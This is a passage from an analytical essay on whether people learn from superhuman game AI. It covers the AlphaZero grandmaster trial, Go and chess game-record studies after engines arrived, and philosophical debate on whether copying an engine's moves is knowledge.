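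The scoring is another weakness, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is a sensible guide, but a position can have more than one good move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the runs on a well-known opening position where players consider two replies about equally good. The network gave one of the replies a probability of 86% to 89% in two runs and only 2% to 5% in the other two. These are the probabilities before any search, which might even them out. Even so, a player could lose a point on some puzzles for choosing a move that AlphaZero would have chosen in another training run.

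The trial therefore measures agreement with one version of AlphaZero, on the kind of puzzle that version was chosen to solve. It didn't test the grandmasters after a delay, and it doesn't show whether they played better chess later. It also had no comparison group, so it can't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

Familiarity with AlphaZero may also have affected the scores. The preprint thanks the players by name, including Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who had already helped McGrath and colleagues analyse AlphaZero's games. Neither version identifies which scores were his. His previous experience would probably have raised his starting score and left him less to learn, so it is more likely to have hidden an improvement than to have created one.

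Schut and colleagues are mostly careful in interpreting the result. They write that it "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study. In their abstract, however, they say the trial shows that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level. It is fairer to say that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, and that learning the concepts is one plausible reason.

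### Whether the concepts were new

Even a perfect trial would not show whether the players learned something new to humanity. The grandmasters, who know chess history well, called some of the ideas new. But every part of the bishop puzzle is familiar. Players have long provoked pawn moves to create weaknesses, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the novelty lies in the combination of these elements and the kind of position where AlphaZero uses them.

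The researchers conjecture that people learn which ideas belong in which positions and then stop considering the others, while AlphaZero formed its own associations between ideas and positions. On this view, the grandmasters already had the necessary concepts and learned to apply them more widely. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) similarly argues that the existing chess vocabulary is roughly sufficient for any single position, whereas a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet.

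That would still be new knowledge, as it was when poker players learned from Libratus when to use a bet they already knew. But it is a smaller claim than finding a concept that no person had ever had. The novelty score doesn't separate the two cases, because either a new combination of old ideas or a completely new idea could produce a vector that can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

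### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial as of October 2026, but other researchers have used parts of the method. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of preferred and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The paper comes with code, so outsiders can check the extraction, which they can't do with AlphaZero.

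*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. The paper examines a different network, which plays at a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. That network evidently relied heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces. AlphaZero's concepts might depend on them too, but the grandmasters' puzzles could not show whether they do.

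Other researchers are trying to supply the written explanations that the grandmasters didn't get. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why the engine Stockfish rates one move above another. They gave a model four positions that followed the better move and four that followed a worse one, and asked it to write a short program that returned "true" only for the first kind. They then tested the program on 24 new positions, including eight near misses, in which the better move had been played but a later mistake had lost its advantage.

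Many of the explanations fitted the examples but failed on the near misses. One was that Black had a pawn on a certain square. Each explanation's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of new positions. The average score for models asked directly ranged from 3% to 17%. Press and Golubev raised the best average to about 30% by first having the models collect features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Many of these features were old ideas, such as having more material or keeping both bishops.

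Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new method's 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 71%. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so an expert's approval is a rather unreliable sign that an explanation is good. Press and Golubev didn't test whether anyone learned from the explanations.

A person studying four puzzles can make the same mistake as those models, by choosing a feature that fits all four but has nothing to do with why the move works. Near misses would be useful in a repeat of the grandmaster trial. The trial can be repeated because Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the players, although AlphaZero's code and games remain private. Half of the new players could start with the original third-phase puzzles to cancel out any difference in difficulty, and others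 could study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions.

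## What game records show about human learning from AI

The trial with four grandmasters used a small set of puzzles. Tournament records cover whole professions over decades, and the players chose their moves with money and titles at stake and no engine to consult. But nobody assigned these players to groups, so it is much easier to show from the records that play changed when engines arrived than to show why.

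### Backgammon in the 1990s

In an early example from backgammon, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network called TD-Gammon through self-play in the early 1990s. The network estimated each side's chances from the position on the board. After every move, training shifted its estimate for the previous position slightly towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The stronger versions also used some features of the position that people had designed, so not everything in them came from self-play.

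Backgammon players roll two dice to move their pieces, called checkers. With some opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts used to use the 1 for "slotting", which means leaving a single checker on a valuable point in the hope of adding a second next turn to form a strong block. But 15 of the opponent's 36 equally likely rolls hit the single checker and send it back to the start. The program TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to advance one of the two checkers furthest from home. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reports that experts came to favor the program's move.

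Experts could check such a choice with rollouts, in which a program plays the position to the end thousands of times after each candidate move, with new dice rolls each time, and compares the average results. This is a better test than a single engine's evaluation, although the program still chooses the moves for both sides. The evidence about people is weaker because Tesauro describes what experts thought and did but doesn't count their moves in tournaments.

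### Scoring 5.8 million Go moves

Researchers have done the counting for Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. In every position, the engine KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score is

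quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97. Scores changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year and strong engines became available in 2017.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a gain of similar size in 750,990 professional moves from 2015 to 2019. It compared play before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first of the new Go engines that anyone could use. Before then, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning probability compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. The gain was largest early in the game, and younger players improved more than older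 ones. The worst mistake in a game also shrank by 4 to 7 points.

### Novel moves

Shin and colleagues also measured each game's novelty by looking for the first move that produced a sequence, counted from the start of the game, that was not already in their database. If earlier games contain the same first nine moves but none continues with the same tenth, move 10 is the novel move. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game scores 50 if its novel move is move 10 and 40 if it is move 20.

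This definition makes novelty easy to count, but a novel move isn't necessarily a new idea. A game that reaches the same position as an earlier one through the same moves in a different order may still count as novel. More than half of the novel moves come before move 10, and 99% of games differ from every earlier game in the database by move 21. Early novelty should become harder to achieve as the database grows, and novelty scores did drift downwards for this reason. The scores rose sharply after the engines arrived.

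To connect the two measures, Shin and colleagues estimated how much the quality of novel moves and of other moves changed, allowing for differences between players and between move numbers. Their estimates give the following averages, in percentage points of winning probability, with other moves before AI set to zero:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
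| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 | +1.11 |

Novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than other moves, which is the study's main evidence for a link between novelty and better play. But novel moves started out worse than other moves and were still about 0.09 points worse after AI, so the extra improvement mostly closed the gap. Under the study's definition, each game also has only one novel move among its first 60, so novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement.

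An early departure from the record could still lead to better positions, but the estimates above don't test that. The title's phrase "by increasing novelty" is therefore stronger than the evidence. Shin and colleagues leave it to future research whether AI made human play more novel and whether that novelty improved it.

### Memorised moves

Players may simply have learned the engines' moves by heart. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

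- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after AI.
- They examined each block of ten moves separately. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, when almost every position is new if you look at the whole board.
- They examined replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These replies improved too.
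- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database and dated them just before the new engines arrived, so that a sequence copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results are good evidence that players did more than memorise sequences from the first move of the game. They are weaker evidence against players having memorised patterns in part of the board. At move 30 the whole board may be new while one corner contains a pattern the player has already studied. Players can also use an engine to find replies to common mistakes and memorise them. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be the first choice of another engine. The 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, which is a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers.

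Another database suggests that players did imitate engines, mostly in the part of the game they could prepare in advance. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that after 2016 professionals chose the engine's preferred move much more often in the first 50 moves. Their agreement with the engine grew far more slowly in the rest of the game.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse about a three-game match in 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points, and won two of the three games. In the second game, he played a long and very complicated corner sequence without a mistake. Morse says Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo.

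But Morse says that players did more than copy the engines' moves. They also learned that they can break off any corner pattern early if a move elsewhere on the board is more urgent. A player with this habit would often leave the recorded sequences early without having memorised a new one, which fits both the rise in novelty and the improvement after move 20. The records don't show how much of the improvement came from this kind of judgement and how much from memory.

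### An engine as the judge

All these scores come from an engine, and the players had trained with similar engines. If KataGo shares a mistaken preference with the engine a player studies, the player can earn a higher score by copying the mistake. The cyclic attack works against KataGo and similar engines, which shows that engines can share such mistakes.

This circularity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so its preferences are usually worth copying. Choi and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that the improvement in move quality helped players win games, so the engine's scores reflect something that affects results. But the size of the improvement remains uncertain. Professionals' results against each other can't show it, because every game has one winner and one loser, however much both players have improved.

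Games against a fixed opponent would measure improvement better. If professionals played the same version of an engine every year, with the same settings, time limits and handicap, a rising win rate would be evidence of improvement that didn't rely on an engine's grading of their moves. It would be best to use an engine they hadn't studied, because Shin Jinseo's memorised sequence helped him against the program he had learned it from.

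His match could have started such a series, since its sponsors hope to hold one every year. But according to Morse, they plan to make KataGo stronger each time, and this year they turned off its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents. Changing these settings would make results from different years hard to compare.

### Corner patterns before and after 2017

Counting which moves people play avoids the circularity, because a count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which moves are good. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted joseki, the standard patterns in the corners, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, and used only the quarter where the first fight took place, since stones elsewhere on the board influence later fights.

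The most common pattern of the AI era rose from a share of almost 0% before February 2017 to 18.7% soon afterwards, while previously popular patterns quickly fell out of use. According to the engine, the new patterns also gave the two players more equal chances, as a joseki should.

At the same time, players concentrated on fewer patterns. The four most common ones together had made up 8% to 13% of play for about 15 years, and then rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

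index = sum of the squared shares of all patterns

If players chose equally among n patterns, the index would be 1/n. It rose from around 0.005 to around 0.05, so professional play became less varied, from the equivalent of an even choice among 200 patterns to an even choice among 20.

The strongest players changed most. Ten patterns grew from about 4% of play among the top tenth of players in 2003 to 66.8% by 2021, and from about 2.5% to 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the best players understand the engines' suggestions more fully. That is possible, but top players may also have more time and computing power for preparation, and their opponents punish inferior patterns more reliably.

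The narrowing may not be a loss. If the old patterns were worse, players had a good reason to drop them. After 2017, professionals also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, where positions vary much more. Still, players who all learn from similar engines may stop exploring patterns those engines underrate.

Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver says that players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns and that these have become the norm in top-level play. The counts support part of this claim, because they show that corner play changed, but they don't identify which program a player learned from. They also go back only to 2003, so they don't establish that the patterns were new to humanity.

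### Changes that began before AlphaGo

Another measure of professional play started to change several years too early for AlphaGo to be the cause. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the parts of a position depend on each other. They treat each connected group of stones and each disputed area as a node in a network. To find the links, they put an extra stone on a random empty point, see how KataGo's prediction of who will own each part changes, and average over several trials. Parts whose predictions tend to change together get a strong link, especially if they are close.

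Their measure of "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths between groups. When tension is high, a single move can change the fate of several groups. If two groups affect each other with strength 1 and a third is settled, the tension is 1. If each of the three affects the other two with strength 1, the tension is 2.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which used tree search without a strong neural network. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, as Choi and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper, so it is hard to see what professionals would have learned from them. The rise might have come from online play or from changes in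 who reached the big tournaments.

The dates are also rough, because Cerioli and colleagues fitted a straight line to averages of about 150 games per four-year period. The line shows an increase over the 47 years, but it can't show when the increase began.

More tension doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have much more tension than professional games, and even more than games of random moves, because beginners fight at close quarters and lose many stones. Modern professionals capture far fewer stones than beginners do, and Cerioli and colleagues find that their games most resemble those of engines. But compared with professionals before 2016, they capture more stones, play slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often. So they seem to fight more, but the tension measure doesn't show whether they fight better.

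The effect of AI looks smaller still in the longest record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He found a burst of new openings in the early 20th century and a loss of variety during the Cold War. He describes the effect of AI on the distribution of opening moves as "modest" and "short-lived". *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), which discusses these results, notes that diversity peaked in the early 1980s. The later decline coincided with a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones, and this shift had started before the new engines.

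Beheim and Choi can both be right because they measured different things. Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of the game, which professionals already played near the corners, usually on one of two or three points. Choi and colleagues looked at the eight moves that follow in a corner. Engines could have greatly changed those later moves while leaving the first two almost unchanged.

People had also been moving towards the engines' choices for a long time. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that, over 300 years of games, human players' moves increasingly matched the choices of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. The increase became much steeper in 2017. Part of the agreement therefore comes from human progress that would probably have continued without engines.

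### How much to credit to the engines

These studies lack the ideal comparison group, professionals who kept playing after 2017 without access to engines, because the engines became public everywhere at about the same time. Choi and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that they have no explicit comparison group and rely instead on how stable the corner patterns had been before then.

A sudden change in play is not enough to show that people learned from AI, because people have also transformed Go without machines. *Shinfuseki* (Rapley, 2025) studies the new opening style that two young players, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, launched in 1933. It emphasised speed and the centre of the board, and many professionals and amateurs took it up, although Rapley argues that the history was more complicated than the usual story of a revolution. Even a remark can change play. Beheim describes an eighth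 move that had become popular in one opening and was winning a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

The corner patterns are better evidence than the timing alone because the professionals' new choices also match the engines' preferences. Soon after professionals could consult engines, they dropped patterns they had used for years and took up ones the engines preferred. A general change in fashion or in the player population wouldn't explain why they chose those particular patterns, so engines very likely caused much of this change.

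Engines probably also improved the quality of opening play. The improvement followed decades of little change and was largest where players could prepare and among younger players, who are often quicker to adopt new tools. Its size is less certain because the scoring is circular. The evidence that engines caused the rise in tension is much weaker, since the rise seems to have begun before there was a strong engine to learn from.

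People can also learn things that don't show up in their game records. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues what he had learned from Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for a version of the game in which players can't talk. When he is under attack, he now fights for regions that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, and is readier to abandon his home territory. He also thinks that the program's risky opening for Germany, which relies on fleets, would probably improve his average results. But he won't play it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game that he might otherwise do well in, so a count of his openings wouldn't show that he had learned anything from it.

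### Chess after AlphaZero

In chess, it is harder to tell which program changed human play, because players had strong engines long before AlphaZero. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* notes that engines became widely available to elite players in the late 1990s and transformed how they prepared. More programs followed in quick succession around the time of AlphaZero:

| Date | What players could study or use |
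|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Conventional engines on their own computers |
| December 2017 | Ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish |
| 2018 | Leela Chess Zero, modelled on AlphaZero |
| December 2018 | A much larger set of AlphaZero's games |
| 2020 | A version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a neural network |

The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player. His statement is good evidence of what inspired him. But DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so players could only study its published games. To see what an engine of this kind would do in their own positions, they had to use Leela.

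AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn towards the enemy king. If grandmasters had started to do this more often in 2019, they could have got the idea from AlphaZero's games, Leela's analysis or the book *Game Changer*, published that year. After 2020 they could also have got it from Stockfish. A simple count of pawn moves before and after December 2017 would not separate these sources.

A more careful count would use the first months of 2018, when AlphaZero's ten games were public and Leela was still weak. It would include only positions where the push was possible and separate those where older engines already recommended it. Few elite games would remain, so only a large effect would be detectable. For later years, researchers could look for positions where AlphaZero's published play differs from Leela's and Stockfish's recommendations. If players followed AlphaZero in those positions, its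 games would be the most likely source.

The variety of first moves in chess also has a longer history than AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues measured it as entropy in bits, where b bits correspond to an even choice among 2^b moves:

| | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent even choice |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | about 1.3 moves |
| Top players, late 20th century | 1.87 | about 3.7 moves |
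| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 | about 20 moves |
| AlphaZero, end of training | 2.86 | about 7.3 moves |

People at first overwhelmingly preferred one move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and gradually accepted others. AlphaZero's network started with all 20 legal moves and narrowed its choice, but still ended with more variety than the top players. These are the network's preferences before any search, and searching might favour fewer moves. Even so, engines trained by self-play don't have to make openings less varied. People might narrow their choices because they all copy an engine's first recommendation, even when it rates several moves almost equally.

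*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) comes closest to the missing comparison, using data from an online chess platform. It grouped players by how much AI feedback they had received on their games and measured how evenly each group spread its play over different openings. Groups with more feedback played a less varied mix of openings (correlation −0.59). This could happen even if AI had no effect, for example if more serious players ask for more feedback and also prefer the standard openings.

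The study therefore also compared play just before and just after the platform changed its feedback feature, using changes to unrelated features as a benchmark. If play had become less varied only because the platform was changing in general, the unrelated changes should have had the same effect. The study concludes from these comparisons that the feedback itself reduced variety. This is better causal evidence than the Go studies have, but it comes from an online platform and measures the effect of ordinary computer analysis, so it is weak evidence about AlphaZero's influence on grandmasters.

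Elite chess players also have a reason to resist this narrowing. An opponent with an engine has probably prepared most thoroughly for the popular lines, so a slightly inferior move that the opponent hasn't studied can be the better choice. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* reports that players tended to be less likely to choose a move if it was popular, whereas earlier research on Go found the opposite tendency.

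## Whether copying a procedure without an explanation counts as knowledge

Professional Go players changed how they play after the new engines arrived, and the game records suggest that they did more than memorise moves. But many of them can't say why the new moves are good. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, which describes how they train. Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning and follows the "blue spot", the mark that shows the engine's preferred next move, while trying to work out the reason for it. According to MIT Technology Review, a 2022 study found that his moves matched an engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players studied. (A match isn't proof of copying, since strong players also find good moves for themselves.)

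Kim Chae-young, one of the top women in Go, told the magazine that she had to abandon much of what she had learned. Her screen shows a winning probability for each move but no explanation. She says that learning from the engine is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players haven't yet been able to deduce the general principles behind the engines' moves.

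Nam may be overstating this a little. Players have learned some principles, such as breaking off a corner pattern when a move elsewhere is more urgent. But that principle doesn't much help someone who can't tell which move is more urgent, and players seem to acquire that judgement as a feeling.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who copies a procedure without an explanation has knowledge. Some say reliable skill is enough, some say the person must also understand why the procedure works, and others say it depends on whether someone can check the result without relying on the AI system.

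### Reliable skill

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Ryle's main argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required thinking of a rule first, then choosing the right rule, which also takes intelligence, would require another rule, and nobody could ever begin. People must therefore be able to exercise some skills without first thinking of a rule.

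This is the strongest argument that Kim Chae-young has knowledge. If her feeling reliably leads to good moves, she knows how to play them, and not giving reasons counts against her no more than it does against the comedian.

But Ryle did not count every success as skill. In one example, a drunk chess player happens to make the move that ruins his opponent's plan, and the spectators put it down to luck because his other moves are hopeless. Ryle also separated habits, where each performance repeats the last, from intelligent skills, where a person adjusts to what happens. A memorised corner sequence is closer to a habit. So Ryle's argument supports crediting knowledge to players who have developed judgement, but not to those who can only recite the sequence.

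Reliabilism, a related theory that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A player's belief that an opening move is good does well by this standard if it is based on KataGo's evaluation, since KataGo is much stronger than any person.

It is hard to say which process the player is using. "Following KataGo in the opening" is very reliable, but "following KataGo when it has a ring of stones to save" is not, as the cyclic attack showed. A reliabilist can reply that the player has knowledge only where the engine is reliable. That seems right, but a player who copies the engine doesn't know where it stops being reliable.

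If a mathematician who reliably spots invalid steps checks an AI's proof line by line and finds none, she knows that the theorem is true. Finding such a proof is a different skill, and checking one doesn't give her that skill or show that she has it.

### Grasping why it works

The demand for reasons goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*. Socrates says that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as one who knows the road. But he adds that correct opinions tend to slip away unless people tie them down by working out the reason.

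Suppose that a Go player has memorised a sequence of 50 moves, 25 of them the opponent's, and that the opponent has just two plausible choices each time. That makes 2²⁵ possible sequences, or about 34 million. Many of the alternatives will be easy to punish, but the memorised line doesn't show how, so the player has to work it out. In 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, an official of the Korea Baduk Association says that people can't follow the engines' lines all the way, so they often leave them at some point, and that fights in the centre frequently start when they do.

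Trusting an authority can give you knowledge. Most people know the distance to the Sun only because astronomers measured it, and a player who copies a move can likewise know that it is good because the Go program KataGo ranks it highest. But the player lacks knowledge of the method, which would make it possible to choose well when the position changes.

A second objection is that the demand for reasons would rule out too much. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors surely know how to treat diabetes with it. A defender of the demand can answer that doctors know which patients the drug helps, what dose to give and when to stop, and that this knowledge came from human experiments. A player who copies a move lacks comparable knowledge unless they have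 also studied when the move fails.

The mathematician is the harder case for this view, because she seems to have every reason there is. In *The Value of Science* (1905), Henri Poincaré compared her situation to watching a game of chess. Someone who knows the rules can confirm that each move is legal, but understanding the game means seeing why the player chose that move over the other legal ones. Similarly, she may see that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones without seeing why anyone would take this route. She has a proof, so in one sense she knows why the theorem holds. But she doesn't yet have a method she could use elsewhere, as people reused the idea behind the AI's proof for Erdős problem 1196.

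### Checking the result independently

Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) argues that philosophers worry too much about opaque networks because they overlook how scientists use them. Scientists often use a network to decide what to investigate and then justify the result in some other way. If the evidence for a promising idea doesn't depend on the network, nobody needs to understand how the network produced it. This argument doesn't address what someone who copies a procedure understands about it.

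One of his examples comes from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from several geometric measurements, and found that three of these affected the prediction far more than the rest. Two mathematicians, Marc Lackenby and András Juhász, combined the three into a new quantity and conjectured a simple relation between it and the signature. The relation held in several large datasets, but the mathematicians found counterexamples and then proved a corrected version.

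The error makes this a better example. The network and the data both supported a false statement, and the mathematicians discovered this because they could test the statement without relying on either. Once they had proved the theorem, the network was no longer part of the reason to believe it.

The mathematician with the AI's proof is in the same position. Her check is equally valid whether the proof came from a language model or a colleague. If she uses Lean to check it, she relies on another program, but people understand how Lean works.

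The Go player has much less evidence. In a local fight, a player can read out the moves and confirm that a group lives or dies. This doesn't work for a choice between two sides of an almost empty board, because the effects may appear 100 moves later. Another engine's opinion is not an independent check if both engines learned by self-play. Game results are an independent check, but they are noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, you would need about 4,400 games with each move. Few players could test an opening move this way, so their confidence in it rests mostly on the engine.

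Duede's argument therefore covers only cases where a separate check exists, and it concerns whether people may believe the result. Checking a result doesn't make someone an expert in the method, so the argument doesn't answer Ryle's question of whether people can now do what the machine did.

### Two bishops against a knight

Chess players faced these problems decades before AlphaGo. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position in which a king and knight near the corner seemed able to draw against a king and two bishops. Experts came to regard the ending as generally drawn.

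In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the whole ending by computer. The method goes backwards from the end of the game:

1. List every arrangement of the five pieces. Apart from rotations and reflections, the two kings can stand in 462 ways, and each of the other three pieces has 64 squares, which gives 462 × 64³, or about 121 million.
2. Mark the positions where White has already won, by checkmate or by safely capturing the knight.
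3. If White is to move, mark any position with a move to a marked one. If Black is to move, mark any position where every move leads to a marked one.
4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing left to mark.

The two bishops generally win, though it can take up to 66 moves. The defence from 1851 only delays White's win. White can force the knight out of its corner, and then has to stop Black from setting up the same defence in another corner.

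Anyone can follow and check this program's four steps. But its output was a table that gave the right move in each position without reasons, so understanding how the program works doesn't teach you how to win the ending.

In a project connected with Michie's research, the chess endgame expert John Roycroft tried to learn the winning method from the database. He made progress and could divide the long wins into phases, but even with free access to perfect answers, he still couldn't win reliably against the database's defence. Michie concluded that people can absorb only a limited amount in this form. A complete record of correct play may be too large to remember and too irregular to work out at the board, so someone would first have to turn it into concepts people can hold in mind. The later experiments in which a complicated rule lowered people's scores also support Michie's conclusion.

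The evidence for a limit is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it comes from one person and one ending. Thompson's table also favours the quickest win, which may not be the easiest to learn. A player would happily use ten extra moves to follow a simpler plan, as long as the win came before the game was drawn under the rules.

Other people did better with databases. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet Thompson that he could beat the computer's defence in a different ending, queen against rook. He failed at first because the computer defended in ways no textbook described. After studying the ending, he tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn spent years with Thompson's databases and wrote books of usable principles he had drawn from them. So part of the obstacle may have been that nobody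 had yet worked out an explanation.

Someone holding any of the three views can accept that consulting the table gives excellent evidence that a position is won, but not the ability to win it or an explanation of why the win exists. Some positions may have no short explanation beyond the fact that every other move fails, in which case a player would have no deeper reason to give.

### Whether the machine has understanding to pass on

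*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Mario Krenn and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles for AI in science. AI can be a "computational microscope", providing information that people could not get by experiment. It can be a source of inspiration, pointing people towards ideas to develop. Or it can be an "agent of understanding", which grasps something new and explains it. Thompson's database fits the role of microscope, and the network in the knot study fits the role of inspiration. In both cases, the understanding had to come from people. Krenn and colleagues knew of no system that filled the last role.

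In one proposed test of understanding, a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions both separately, in a variety of contexts. If the referee can't find a difference in quality between the student's explanations and the teacher's, then by this test the teacher understood the theory.

The referee also questions the teacher, which answers the objection that a good textbook can pass on understanding without having any. A textbook can't answer a question that its author didn't foresee. A more serious problem is that a machine may fail because of the student's limits. If Roycroft couldn't learn the method from the best possible teacher, his failure wouldn't show that the teacher lacked understanding. Passing is therefore good evidence of understanding, but failing is weak evidence against it. The test also doesn't show whether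 a method is new, since a language model could pass by repeating explanations that people wrote.

In the study with the four grandmasters, researchers chose the concepts and the examples, and AlphaZero could not answer questions. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins, Been Kim acknowledges that the chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems if they could not explain the method to colleagues. Krenn says in the same piece that physicists will probably soon have computer solutions they cannot understand, which he considers unacceptable. He hopes that other tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, will break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

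In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina assesses AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. An animal that solves a new problem by insight tries out possible actions in its mind before acting, rather than trying things until one works. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search does something similar, because it examines possible continuations before choosing a move. But she thinks AlphaGo lacks another part of creative problem solving, the ability to apply knowledge across different domains, since it could only play Go.

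To the objection that tree search is only fast trial and error, Halina would presumably reply that the errors happen in a model of the game and not on the board, which also separates planning from trial and error in an animal. There is still a real difference in scale, since AlphaGo considered many thousands of continuations and a person considers only a handful.

Even a human expert who is brilliant in only one field can apply planning to a card game or a train journey, whereas AlphaGo would have needed new training just to play on a larger board. This is a possible reply to the objection that demanding generality is unfair because many human experts are specialists. The language models that solved Erdős problems are far more general than AlphaGo, so this part of her argument doesn't apply to them.

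The part of Halina's argument that is useful to a learner concerns search. If a program examines continuations, people can inspect them, and a line that shows how a natural move fails is a kind of reason. But the line doesn't supply a general principle, and the program's initial estimate of which moves are worth examining comes from its network, which provides no line to inspect.

### Four tests for a learner

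The disagreement gets smaller once a claim specifies what the person can do. An assessor can test four abilities separately.

A test of knowledge should give the learner positions or problems that were not in the material. Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo in July 2026 was a test of this kind. In 서울신문's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he says that he lost the first game too easily after the engine played an opening move he had never seen. In the second, his memorised sequence ended with much of the board still open. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that at move 102 he then cut a large group in two, although KataGo's calculations gave fighting a lower chance of winning, and that the cut secured his advantage. He won the third game with a plan of his own, which relied on the engine always playing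 its top choice. Someone who could only recite memorised moves would not have won the match, but it doesn't show how much he learned from engines, because he had a two-stone start and prepared for this opponent.

To test whether a player can explain a move, the assessor should ask for a prediction, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A player who says that a shoulder hit in Go works because a nearby group is weak should be able to say what would happen if that group were strong. The assessor can then change the position and check the prediction.

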